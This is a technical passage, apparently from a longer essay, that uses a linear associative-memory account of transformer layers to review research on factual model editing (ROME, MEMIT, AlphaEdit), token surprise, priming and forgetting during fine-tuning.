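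Editing causes damage well before the collapse. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked successive edits to GPT-J and found that, under both ROME and MEMIT, neighbourhood scores fell steadily and the model lost earlier edits. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT. A linear memory should behave this way, because nothing restores the old values after each write.

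Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by confining writes to directions that the stored keys don't use. They collected keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and computed the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvalue of zero means that no key in the sample has any component along that eigenvector. The matrix P projects onto these unused directions, so PK₀ = 0, and any change of the form ΔP leaves the layer's output for all 100,000 keys exactly as it was. With K_p as the keys of earlier edits, the update is

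Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys.

For a single fact written to one layer, the formulas above imply that all these methods write the same residual r and differ only in the direction of the write. The last column gives the change in the output at another key q, as a multiple of r.

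| Method | Direction of the write | Change at q, divided by r |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | k | β(k·q) |
| ROME | C⁻¹k | kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k |
| MEMIT | C₀⁻¹k | kᵀC₀⁻¹q / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k) |
| AlphaEdit, first edit | Pk | kᵀPq / (1 + kᵀPk) |

ROME and MEMIT shrink common directions, whereas AlphaEdit removes them. Because of the 1 in the last two denominators, MEMIT and AlphaEdit make a smaller write but leave part of the error uncorrected.

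### Damage after thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on efficacy and 94.2 on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65 on both. But the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5 to 67.9 under AlphaEdit, so the protection did not extend to many of the facts closest to the edits. One likely reason is that the neighbours' keys lie partly outside the directions covered by the sampled keys. Another is that AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, edits several layers, so its edits to lower layers change the keys in upper layers after it has computed the projection P.

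Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy in per cent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

At 5,000 edits, the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were also close to 50 per cent for all four models. Choosing between the old and new answers at random would give about the same score, so the edits seem to have erased the models' preference between the two answers rather than just weakened some facts. General ability also declined, with Llama 3 8B falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 10,000 edits.

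A limit of this kind makes sense for a linear memory, because if writes can use only the directions in P, the layer can store no more exact new values than there are directions. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may be running out of these directions. However, GPT-J's efficacy at 10,000 edits is hard to explain if the memory is full, and they leave open whether its recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

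They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits. Correcting a fault in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they couldn't determine whether the remaining fault lay in the code or in the edits. Either way, a badly damaged model can still get a high efficacy score, because the score compares the probabilities of just two answers.

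AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. With 2,000 edits, it worked on Qwen2.5 3B (99.8 per cent efficacy and a neighbourhood score of 80.0, down from 84.0) but failed on Gemma 2 2B (45.3 per cent efficacy). Suresh and Hariharan attribute the failure to a normalization step that Gemma 2 applies to the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden vector. This step rescales the memory's output, so the model no longer receives the value that the editor calculated. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by compensating for the rescaling. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is weak evidence about linear memories because the unedited model scored almost at random in their setup.

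### The key belongs to the subject

A transformer of this kind computes the vector at each token from only that token and the ones before it. If questions about the Space Needle's city, height and architect all begin with "The Space Needle", they therefore produce the same key at the end of those words. The memory view predicts that writing "Paris" at this key will also disturb answers about the Space Needle that are unrelated to its location.

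Experiments confirm that editing one fact about a subject affects the subject's other facts more than it affects facts about other subjects. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) tested single MEMIT edits on 1,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL. The score for leaving the subject's other facts unchanged fell from 100 to 61.3, while the score for other subjects fell only from 78.7 to 77.4. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. After a MEMIT edit, the models preferred the new answer to the correct one on 70 to 75 per cent of questions about a different property of the same subject, but on only 18 to 21 per cent of questions about the edited property of a different subject. Some of the errors on different subjects may not come from editing, because unedited models also get some of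 these comparisons wrong.

Edited models often make mistakes like naming Paris as the Space Needle's architect after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris. A person who learned the new location would not make this mistake, but the models do because both questions produce the same key. This supports the memory view more strongly than a high efficacy score does. The later layers must also affect the answer, though, because the correct one still wins in more than a quarter of cases.

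The keys for different subjects are distinct but still overlap. *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?*, a paper from a 2025 workshop on associative memories, measured the angles between keys in the second feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. Keys for randomly chosen tokens were close to orthogonal, as a linear memory with little crosstalk requires. Keys at subject tokens, which models use to recall facts, were significantly less orthogonal. A layer can therefore have little crosstalk on average text but more between the facts that an editor wants to change.

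Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, attribute much of this overlap to features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. They computed keys for 10,000 subjects, found the directions that account for most of the keys' total squared length, and removed those directions from the key before writing each edit. Their method preserved unedited facts much better than AlphaEdit on Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, with no loss of editing performance. It also restricts the value to two directions, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the change in the key. The result still fits the memory view's explanation of constant shifts, which relies on keys sharing a component.

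### Where the original fact was

The ROME paper treated the method's success as evidence that models store facts in the layers it edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared how much information about the fact was present at each layer, as estimated by causal tracing, with how well ROME could overwrite the fact there.

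Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger traces (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits within that range still changed them.

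On average, ROME achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success when they used paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, other editing methods or a second dataset. Tracing explained the most in an artificial task in which the model had to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, but even there it added only about 3 per cent to the variance explained.

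One proposal is that many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do. Each layer adds its output to the same hidden vector, so what one layer adds can outweigh what several others add. On this account, editing changes the model's output, but the original fact may still be stored in the weights.

Causal tracing was useful for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But causal tracing doesn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

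The same is true of Mamba, a different kind of model with no attention or feed-forward blocks. Each Mamba block contains three matrices, one feeding the mechanism that carries information between tokens, one controlling a gate, and one producing the block's output. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME to each of these matrices on 2,000 CounterFact facts. Editing any one of them worked well over a range of early and middle layers, so they can't all be the single place where the model keeps its facts. For an edit to work, a matrix seems to need only a key that identifies the subject and enough later computation to turn its output into an answer.

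This is evidence against a strong version of the memory view, in which particular layers store facts as separate key-value pairs. A weaker version still holds, and it is the one that matters for fine-tuning. In this version, changes to a matrix act like writes to a memory, with no assumption about how pretraining arranged the contents.

### Edits that move other keys

Forecasts based on key overlap also depend on the keys staying fixed. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2025) examined how editing facts about one subject affects the model's internal vectors for others. They trained a two-layer transformer on text about 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three different circular orders. The text stated facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise from another in a given order. After training, the model's hidden vectors for the entities formed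 rings that matched these orders.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts, for instance to give an entity a new neighbour. The edits distorted the vectors of many other entities and sometimes destroyed the ring, an effect they call representation shattering. When this happened, the models also made errors on facts that the edit should have left alone and on questions that required combining several facts. The further an edit moved an entity round the ring, the worse the distortion. Llama and Mamba models showed similar effects when the researchers edited facts about the days of the week, which also form a ring in some language models.

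We would expect this link with distance from a linear memory if the stored values also form a ring. On a circle of radius one with 2,048 evenly spaced points, adjacent points are about 0.003 apart and opposite points are 2 apart. Moving an entity to the opposite side therefore takes a much larger residual than swapping it with its neighbour, and so causes more spillover.

The later effects of an edit are harder to predict from overlap alone, because the edit also changes the keys in the layers above. A subject that the edit never mentioned may then retrieve something else, and the error is greatest for large edits. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. A small model trained only on rings probably has far more entangled entities than a large language model, and most single edits to real models leave neighbouring facts intact.

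### From edits to ordinary fine-tuning

A successful edit shows that a rank-one change to one matrix can alter an answer across many phrasings. A gradient step is a sum of rank-one changes, so fine-tuning could install facts in the same way. But the edit doesn't show that fine-tuning does, and the edit's neighbourhood score probably makes fine-tuning look safer than it is.

Plain gradient descent writes along the key without a counterpart to C⁻¹ or P, so every write includes, at full strength, whatever component the keys share. It also writes at all the token positions that affect the loss, usually in every layer. If the shop from the earlier example fine-tunes its model on "What time do you open on Sunday?", some of the correction goes to keys for "What time" and "on Sunday", which the question about the library may share. ROME would write only at a subject's name.

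The value differs too. ROME finds v* by running gradient descent through all the later layers until the answer changes, then solves for the matrix. The linear memory explains how the layer stores this vector, but the vector means "Paris" only because of how the rest of the network processes it. Fine-tuning finds the value and stores it at the same time, in small steps, while the later layers also change. The whole-network view has an advantage here because its kernel takes the later layers into account.

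Nearly all the editing evidence also concerns short statements about named subjects. A fine-tuning run that teaches a model to be polite or to give harmful advice has no subject name to serve as an address. The keys in such a run may share little beyond what they share with all text. If so, the memory view would predict roughly the same shift in the layer's output for every input.

The editing results therefore favour forecasting a fine-tuning run's spillover from the overlap between raw keys, rather than keys adjusted by C, and counting every token position, not just the end of a name. This forecast should apply to runs short enough that the keys have not changed much.

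## Does the size of the update track surprise?

The memory view predicts that the model's error on a training example sets the size of the update. That size can be measured in at least three ways, and surprise relates differently to each: how much one gradient step changes the weights, how much the weights must change in total before the model has learned the example, and how much the model's answers to other questions change.

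### One step levels off, but the total keeps growing

The size of a gradient step on a target token with probability p is roughly proportional to the token's residual, 1 − p. The table compares this residual with surprise. The last column gives ln((1 − p)/p), the rise in the token's logit, relative to the others, that would bring its probability to 0.5.

| Probability p | Surprise (nats) | Residual 1 − p | Logit rise needed to reach 0.5 |
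|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.91 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11.51 | 0.99999 | 11.51 |

Going from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵ multiplies surprise by five but makes the first step only about 11 per cent larger.

More surprising tokens take more steps to learn. The residual stays close to 1 until the token is fairly probable, so training keeps making nearly full-sized writes. Suppose a residual of 1 raises the token's relative logit by 0.5 per step. Gradient descent then needs 6 steps to bring a token from 0.1 to 0.5, 16 steps from 10⁻³, and 25 steps from 10⁻⁵. For very improbable tokens, the total logit change needed to reach 0.5 is almost exactly equal to the surprise. The prediction that extra surprise makes little difference among such tokens therefore holds for a single step, but not for a run long enough to learn them.

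### Gradients measured in real models

In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured gradients in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while training it with reinforcement learning to solve logic puzzles. They also proved that the size of the gradient from a single token at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At the output, these multiples are about 1 and √2. The lower limit applies when the other tokens share the remaining probability evenly, and the upper limit applies when one of them has all of it.

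The limits are wider apart for layers farther from the output, because each layer the gradient passes through can stretch or shrink it. If each of 30 layers multiplied the gradient by something between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper limit would end up about 410 times the lower one. The theorem therefore allows a lot of scatter, and the measurements by Yang and colleagues are more informative. They found that the size of the gradient over all the model's weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p. However, they sorted tokens into only four probability bands, and the lowest covered everything below 0.25, so their results can't show whether gradients level off as the probability falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

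*ProFit* (2026) derives a similar lower limit on gradient size for ordinary fine-tuning, assuming that the weights can change every logit independently. This limit implies that surprising tokens have large gradients, but not that the gradients stop growing as surprise increases.

The levelling off is a property of cross-entropy loss and may not occur with other training methods, such as a form of distillation in which a student model generates text and a teacher model scores it. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the size of the logit gradient as 2(1 − p) times the gap between the two models' log-probabilities. That gap has no upper limit. Across 1.18 million tokens, the gradients calculated from this formula were larger on average for tokens to which the student had given a low probability, partly because large gaps were more common among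 them.

### From the error to the weights

Two tokens with the same residual can change the weights by different amounts, partly because their keys can differ in length. The size of the change to a matrix scales with the error times the key's length, and its effect on the output at that key grows with the square of the length. Normalization gives the vectors entering many of a transformer's matrices similar lengths. But the key for the second matrix of a feed-forward block is the output of a nonlinear function, so it can be much longer for some tokens than for others.

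Training also averages the gradient over all the tokens in a batch, so each token's write competes with the others. Yang and colleagues tested this by using plain gradient descent to update the model on only some of the tokens. When they trained only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the pattern of changes closely matched a full update. Tokens with probabilities above 0.75 changed more in this test, although they contributed nothing to the update, than when the model was trained on them alone. Of the high-probability tokens that a full update was supposed to make more probable, slightly fewer than half became more probable.

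This fits the memory view well, because spillover from surprising tokens can outweigh the small write of a token the model already predicts.

Many runs also clip gradients. If the gradient for a batch is longer than a set limit, the training program scales it down to that limit. If one very surprising token makes the gradient five times the limit, clipping cuts every token's contribution to a fifth. Once the gradient exceeds the limit, further surprise changes the direction of the step but not its length.

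Adam loosens the link further. For each weight, it keeps one running average of the gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v. Leaving out some corrections, each step is

Δw = −η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient is steady, m and √v are about the same size, so the weight moves by about η at every step whether the gradient is large or small.

Adam doesn't treat all examples alike, however, because v changes slowly. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady, and one example then produces a gradient ten times as large. At Adam's usual settings, this example moves the weight about 9.5 times as far as an ordinary example, spread over the following steps. A gradient a hundred times as large moves it only about 30 times as far. Adam therefore preserves much of the differences in gradient size between examples in the same run, but removes most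 of those between weights and between runs. If every example in a run is surprising, v rises to match, and the steps are no larger than in a run on predictable text.

### When tiny errors cause large updates

Removing the differences in step size between weights can damage a model. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) reports such damage in mostly English-language models trained on Korean text. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in the final matrix. If a token never appears in the training data, the gradient pushes its logit down at every step, in proportion to the small probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a residual of only −10⁻⁶, so under plain gradient descent its row would hardly move. But the push nearly always has the same sign, so Adam turns it into a step of almost full size.

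Han and colleagues tested whether these rows matter by freezing groups of weights during training. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on English text and code. Freezing the entries of the final matrix with the smallest typical gradients cut forgetting by 31 to 51 per cent in five models, without reducing what they learned about Korean. Freezing the input vectors with equally small gradients made almost no difference.

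Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for just the final matrix removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. The larger ε shrinks the step when √v is well below 10⁻⁴ and has less effect on weights with larger gradients.

These results contradict the prediction that small residuals barely change the weights, at least for runs that use Adam. A forecast based on the size of the errors would miss much of the forgetting.

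The problem depends on the training data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, which use mostly familiar vocabulary, freezing the final matrix removed less than 3 per cent of the forgetting. The problem is therefore probably minor for a shop that trains a model on English questions about opening hours. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that forgetting depends on how training optimizes the model, even when the model has enough capacity and training includes a signal to retain old data.

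### How far the weights move in total

The total change to the weights tends to be larger when the training data are surprising. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, trained low-rank adapters on a set of short Python programming problems. They compared the original human-written solutions with solutions that the model had written itself or rephrased. They also tried leaving tokens of the original solutions out of the loss if their perplexity, which for a single token is 1/p, was above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4).

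The table gives the length of the total weight change.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 17.75 | 5.69 |
| Solutions rephrased by the model | 7.31 | 5.78 |
| Solutions written by the model | 6.53 | 4.03 |
| Original solutions without surprising tokens | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Leaving out about a quarter of the tokens reduced the weight change in Llama by a factor of 32. This is roughly what the memory view would predict, because the remaining tokens already had small residuals. The other rows fit that view less well. In Gemma, rephrasing the solutions didn't reduce the weight change at all. In both models, training on the model's own solutions changed the weights around ten times as much as training on the masked originals, although Llama's own solutions were, on average, very predictable to it.

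The total change in the weights also depends on the directions of successive steps. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. Steps on the same sentence probably point in similar directions and add up, while steps on varied examples partly cancel. Adam's rescaling also partly prevents the steps on a repeated sentence from shrinking as the model learns it.

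### The Outlandish experiments

The evidence so far concerns the weights. The most direct evidence on how surprise affects other answers comes from Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, they trained models on one short text at a time and measured how far the text's last word spread to other contexts, an effect they call "priming".

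Their dataset, Outlandish, contains 1,320 texts, most of them written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text has one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword fall into 11 categories, from plain facts to randomly scrambled words. One text makes false statements about hurricanes, then says people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

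Sun and colleagues used two scores, both of which compare the keyword's probability before and after training:

memorization = P_after(keyword | training text) / P_before(keyword | training text)

priming = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

"Training text" here means the part before the keyword. The test prompts, such as "The color of the sand typically is", have the same theme but are otherwise unrelated.

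For each of the 1,320 Outlandish texts, they took a fresh copy of the model and continued training it on either instructions or Wikipedia articles, in batches of eight. The Outlandish text replaced one of the eight examples in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They used Adam with a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and repeated the experiment with versions of PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama.

They then compared eight measurements of each text, all taken before training, with the logarithm of its priming score. These included the text's length, its readability, the model's loss on the whole text, and the entropy and probability at the keyword. Keyword probability had the strongest average correlation with priming. Keywords with a probability below about 10⁻³ caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. This pattern appeared in all three model families.

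The relationship also took very little training to produce. It was already clear after the text had appeared three times, even when only one in every 20 batches contained it. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relationship was much weaker. The effect therefore depends on changing the weights, not just on exposure to strange text.

### Could the score create the correlation?

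The priming score divides by the keyword's probability before training, which could produce a misleading correlation. A rare word such as "vermilion" tends to have a low probability in both the training text and the test prompts. If training raised every keyword's probability by the same amount, rare words would get higher priming scores only because they started lower.

That can't explain the correlation among texts that share a keyword. For a given model, all 110 "vermilion" texts use the same test prompts, so their denominators are the same and only the training text varies. Sun and colleagues plotted the 12 keywords separately, and the relationship held within keywords.

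Another weakness of the score is that it averages ratios. Suppose a keyword's probability rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ on one prompt and from 0.01 to 0.02 on another. The ratios are 1,000 and 2, so the average is 501, although only the second change could noticeably affect what the model writes. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by sampling text from the trained models and counting how often the keyword appeared. They still found the relationship with keyword probability.

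### Which kind of size explains priming?

If priming followed the size of a single gradient step, it would vary mostly among fairly probable keywords, because the residual rises from 0.5 to 0.999 as the probability falls from 0.5 to 10⁻³, and then hardly changes. Sun and colleagues instead found little priming above 10⁻³ and a great deal below it.

The total logit change fits better. Suppose training raises the keyword's probability to 0.5 in its original context, and the key for a test prompt overlaps the training key by 0.3. In a linear memory, the keyword's logit on the test prompt then rises 0.3 times as much as it did in training. As long as the keyword remains improbable there, this multiplies its probability by about e raised to the size of the logit increase. The priming score is then about 2 for a keyword whose probability started at 0.1, 8 for one at 10⁻³, and 32 for one at 10⁻⁵.

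On this account, the logarithm of the priming score should rise linearly with surprise, with a slope equal to the key overlap. This matches the direction of the result but doesn't explain why there would be a threshold at 10⁻³.

Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that surprising texts cause more priming because the model has to change more to memorize them. If so, memorization and priming should rise together during training. Over the first five steps, they did in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They also didn't rise together in the same way in FLAN, a fine-tuned version of PaLM-2 with the same architecture, so architecture can't fully explain the difference. Sun and colleagues write that "the mechanism still eludes us".

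This is a serious problem for the simple memory account. Some noise would be unsurprising, because texts differ in how much their keys overlap with those of the test prompts. The memorization score also stops rising once the keyword's probability is close to 1, even if its logit continues to grow. But neither explains why the link would be clear in one model and absent in its fine-tuned version.

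With Adam at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about 0.001 over 20 steps, however large the error is, so a more surprising keyword probably didn't make the total update much larger. It may have increased the share of the update that went towards the keyword rather than the rest of the text and the other seven examples in the batch.

### Two ways to reduce priming

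A correlation across texts doesn't show whether surprise causes priming, because texts with improbable keywords are also stranger in other ways. Sun and colleagues therefore changed the keyword's probability while keeping the text's content the same.

For each keyword, Gemini rewrote the four texts that caused the most priming, 48 in all, so that related words led up to the keyword. For example, one text stated that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version said that the banana is a bright red-orange colour, "more accurately described as vermilion". After "red-orange", the word "vermilion" is much less surprising. Training on these "stepping-stone" versions reduced the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The models still memorized the original texts.

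Choosing the worst 48 texts could exaggerate the benefit, since extreme scores tend to be lower when measured again. But Sun and colleagues also tried plain rewrites and texts that spelled out the consequences of each claim, and these reduced priming less. That is good evidence that the keyword's surprise matters.

The stepping-stone text moves some of the surprise from the keyword to the words before it. The priming score counts only the keyword, so a model that now calls sand "red-orange" would still look like a success.

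The other method, "ignore-topk" pruning, changes the update instead of the text. At the end of training, Sun and colleagues reversed the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes. Median priming fell by 96 per cent in PaLM-2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama, while memorization stayed largely intact. Next-word prediction on Wikipedia didn't get worse in PaLM-2. Reversing only the largest 4 per cent had a mild effect. Keeping only the largest 15 per cent of changes preserved both memorization and priming.

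The scores make the fact and its spillover look more separate than they are, so this result does not show that the model stores them in different weights. If pruning lowered the keyword's logit by 3 in every context, the priming score would fall by 95 per cent wherever the keyword is improbable. The memorization score would hardly change, because a keyword with a probability of 99.8 per cent in the training text would drop only to about 95 per cent. A fair comparison would report how much the logit fell both in the training text and in other contexts.

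We may still learn something about the largest changes from this result. Under Adam, the weights that move furthest are mainly those whose gradients keep the same sign from step to step. If these weights respond to features that many inputs share, reversing their changes would reduce spillover more than it reduces memorization. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Surprising tokens and forgetting

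Fine-tuning can spill over as priming, which adds a new answer where it doesn't belong, or as forgetting, which researchers usually measure as a loss of skill on unrelated tasks. To test whether surprising tokens cause forgetting, Wu and colleagues left different sets of tokens out of the loss. The table shows the average change in Gemma 2 2B's scores on other tasks after it trained on the Python problems.

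| Tokens left out | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −38.2% |
| A random 25% | −8.6% |
| The least surprising 25% | −7.9% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 (6% of tokens) | −2.9% |
| Perplexity above 2.5 (24% of tokens) | +0.4% |

Tokens with a perplexity above 1,000 have a probability below 10⁻³, the same level at which priming became noticeable in the Outlandish experiments. Leaving out this small group prevented more damage than leaving out a random quarter of the tokens.

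But leaving out a random quarter of the tokens, or even the least surprising quarter, also prevented most of the damage. The memory view doesn't explain this, because the least surprising tokens should contribute almost nothing. Training on all the tokens at this learning rate may have been unstable, so that almost any change helped. At a rate 200 times lower, it reduced scores on other tasks by only 4.7 per cent.

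How much a model forgets when trained on surprising tokens evidently depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on all the tokens while using weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting. The total weight change was between 0.54 and 0.75, about the same as the 0.55 they got by leaving out surprising tokens. Scores on other tasks still fell by between 3.5 and 11.2 per cent, and the smallest weight change went with the largest fall. When they left out the surprising tokens, scores rose by 1.9 per cent.

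*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that process both images and text. Training on reasoning that the model had generated during reinforcement learning interfered less with earlier knowledge than training on higher-perplexity reasoning written by GPT-4o. The two kinds of reasoning may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than masking individual tokens provides.

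### Confident mistakes

Two tokens can be equally surprising even though the model's predictions were very different. The model may have spread its probability over many tokens, or it may have put almost all of it on one other token. Entropy, the average surprise under the model's own probabilities, is high in the first case and low in the second.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that most forgetting comes from tokens with both low probability and low entropy, which they call confident conflicts. In their example, the model predicts "ball" but the training data contain "truncated icosahedron". When they left out tokens in the lowest 15 per cent on both measures, forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks.

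They then developed a gentler method that multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They trained three models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' average scores on general benchmarks by 4.6, 6.0 and 3.2 points. With entropy weighting, the scores fell by 1.0, 3.9 and 1.1 points, and the models did about as well at mathematics as with ordinary fine-tuning. On the smallest model, weighting tokens by their probability alone lowered the average score by 3.0 points, and the model learned less mathematics.

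The general average covers only three benchmarks, and most of the smallest model's drop comes from one of them, CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that model's CLUEWSC score by 10.7 points and its other two scores by 1.5 points or less. Still, the entropy weighting reduced the average drop in all three models.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce, compared with the smaller ones from uncertain predictions. This difference in size can't be the main reason when the target tokens have the same probability. At a probability of 10⁻³, the residual has a length of about 1.0 if the remaining probability is spread thinly and 1.4 if it all belongs to one wrong token. The total logit change needed to raise the target's probability to 0.5 is the same in both cases.

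*GMTS* (2026) found that gradients grow with entropy when models train on text they generated themselves. The two findings are compatible because a token sampled from a low-entropy prediction usually has a high probability and therefore a small residual. Confident conflicts mostly arise when the training text comes from another source.

The memory view suggests a different explanation, based on which logits the write lowers. If the model was unsure, the write lowers many logits by a tiny amount each. If it was sure of "ball", nearly all of the reduction falls on "ball" and spreads to every context with a similar key, including many where "ball" was probably the right word. The damage would then come from suppressing one useful answer, which surprise alone wouldn't reveal.

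### Change on the new task as a predictor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting. The size of the weight change, like other candidates they tested, did not predict it consistently. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task was a better predictor. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved, as the average difference in log-probability between the two models, weighted by the original model's probabilities.

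In a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variance in how much the network forgot about classifying clothes. In language models, it explained 71 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed labels for the digit task that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused less than ordinary fine-tuning.

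Surprising data often force a large divergence, but surprise and divergence are different measures. Raising a token's probability to 0.5 while shrinking the others in proportion gives a divergence of about 0.69 nats, whether the token started at 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. Like the residual, this divergence levels off as surprise grows, and it then depends mainly on how certain the model becomes of the new answer. If training continues until the token's probability reaches 0.99, the divergence rises to about 4.6 nats.

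Later evidence for the link was more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between this divergence and the loss of performance on other tasks, across models, methods and datasets. In some comparisons, a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting.

All these measures describe the new data or the model's response to them, and leave out how well the model knew the old material. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, then measured how much its loss had risen on 50,000 of the earlier instruction examples. Loss rose more on examples that had been more surprising to the base model, before any instruction training. The same set of writes can therefore damage one old answer and leave another intact, even if both receive the same amount of spillover.

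## Does key overlap predict which other answers change?

Surprise helps to predict how much fine-tuning changes a model, but not which other answers will change. In the memory view, key overlap determines which ones do. For example, fine-tuning should change the model's answer about the shop's hours when a customer asks in different words, but not its answer about the library's hours. A linear memory treats both kinds of answer alike, so it should be better at predicting damage than at predicting what a model will infer from a new fact.

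### Learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan and colleagues asked models short factual questions, such as what a country's capital is, 20 times each with varying prompts. They called a fact known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts left out of the training data.

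During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 per cent. That accuracy then fell to 78 per cent as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, it stayed at about 96 per cent. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern with a slightly smaller drop. The damage therefore comes from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. We would expect this if known facts have small residuals and so cause only small writes.

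Training only the feed-forward weights gave almost the same result as training the whole model. Training only the attention weights kept held-out accuracy at 93 per cent, but the model learned 1 per cent of the new facts.

### Similar names cause more forgetting

To test the role of overlap, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question and the training method were the same for both groups.

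The model learned all the invented facts in every run, from 1,000 facts up to a million. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. If fine-tuning had only used up the model's capacity, or only taught it to answer questions regardless of what it knew, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

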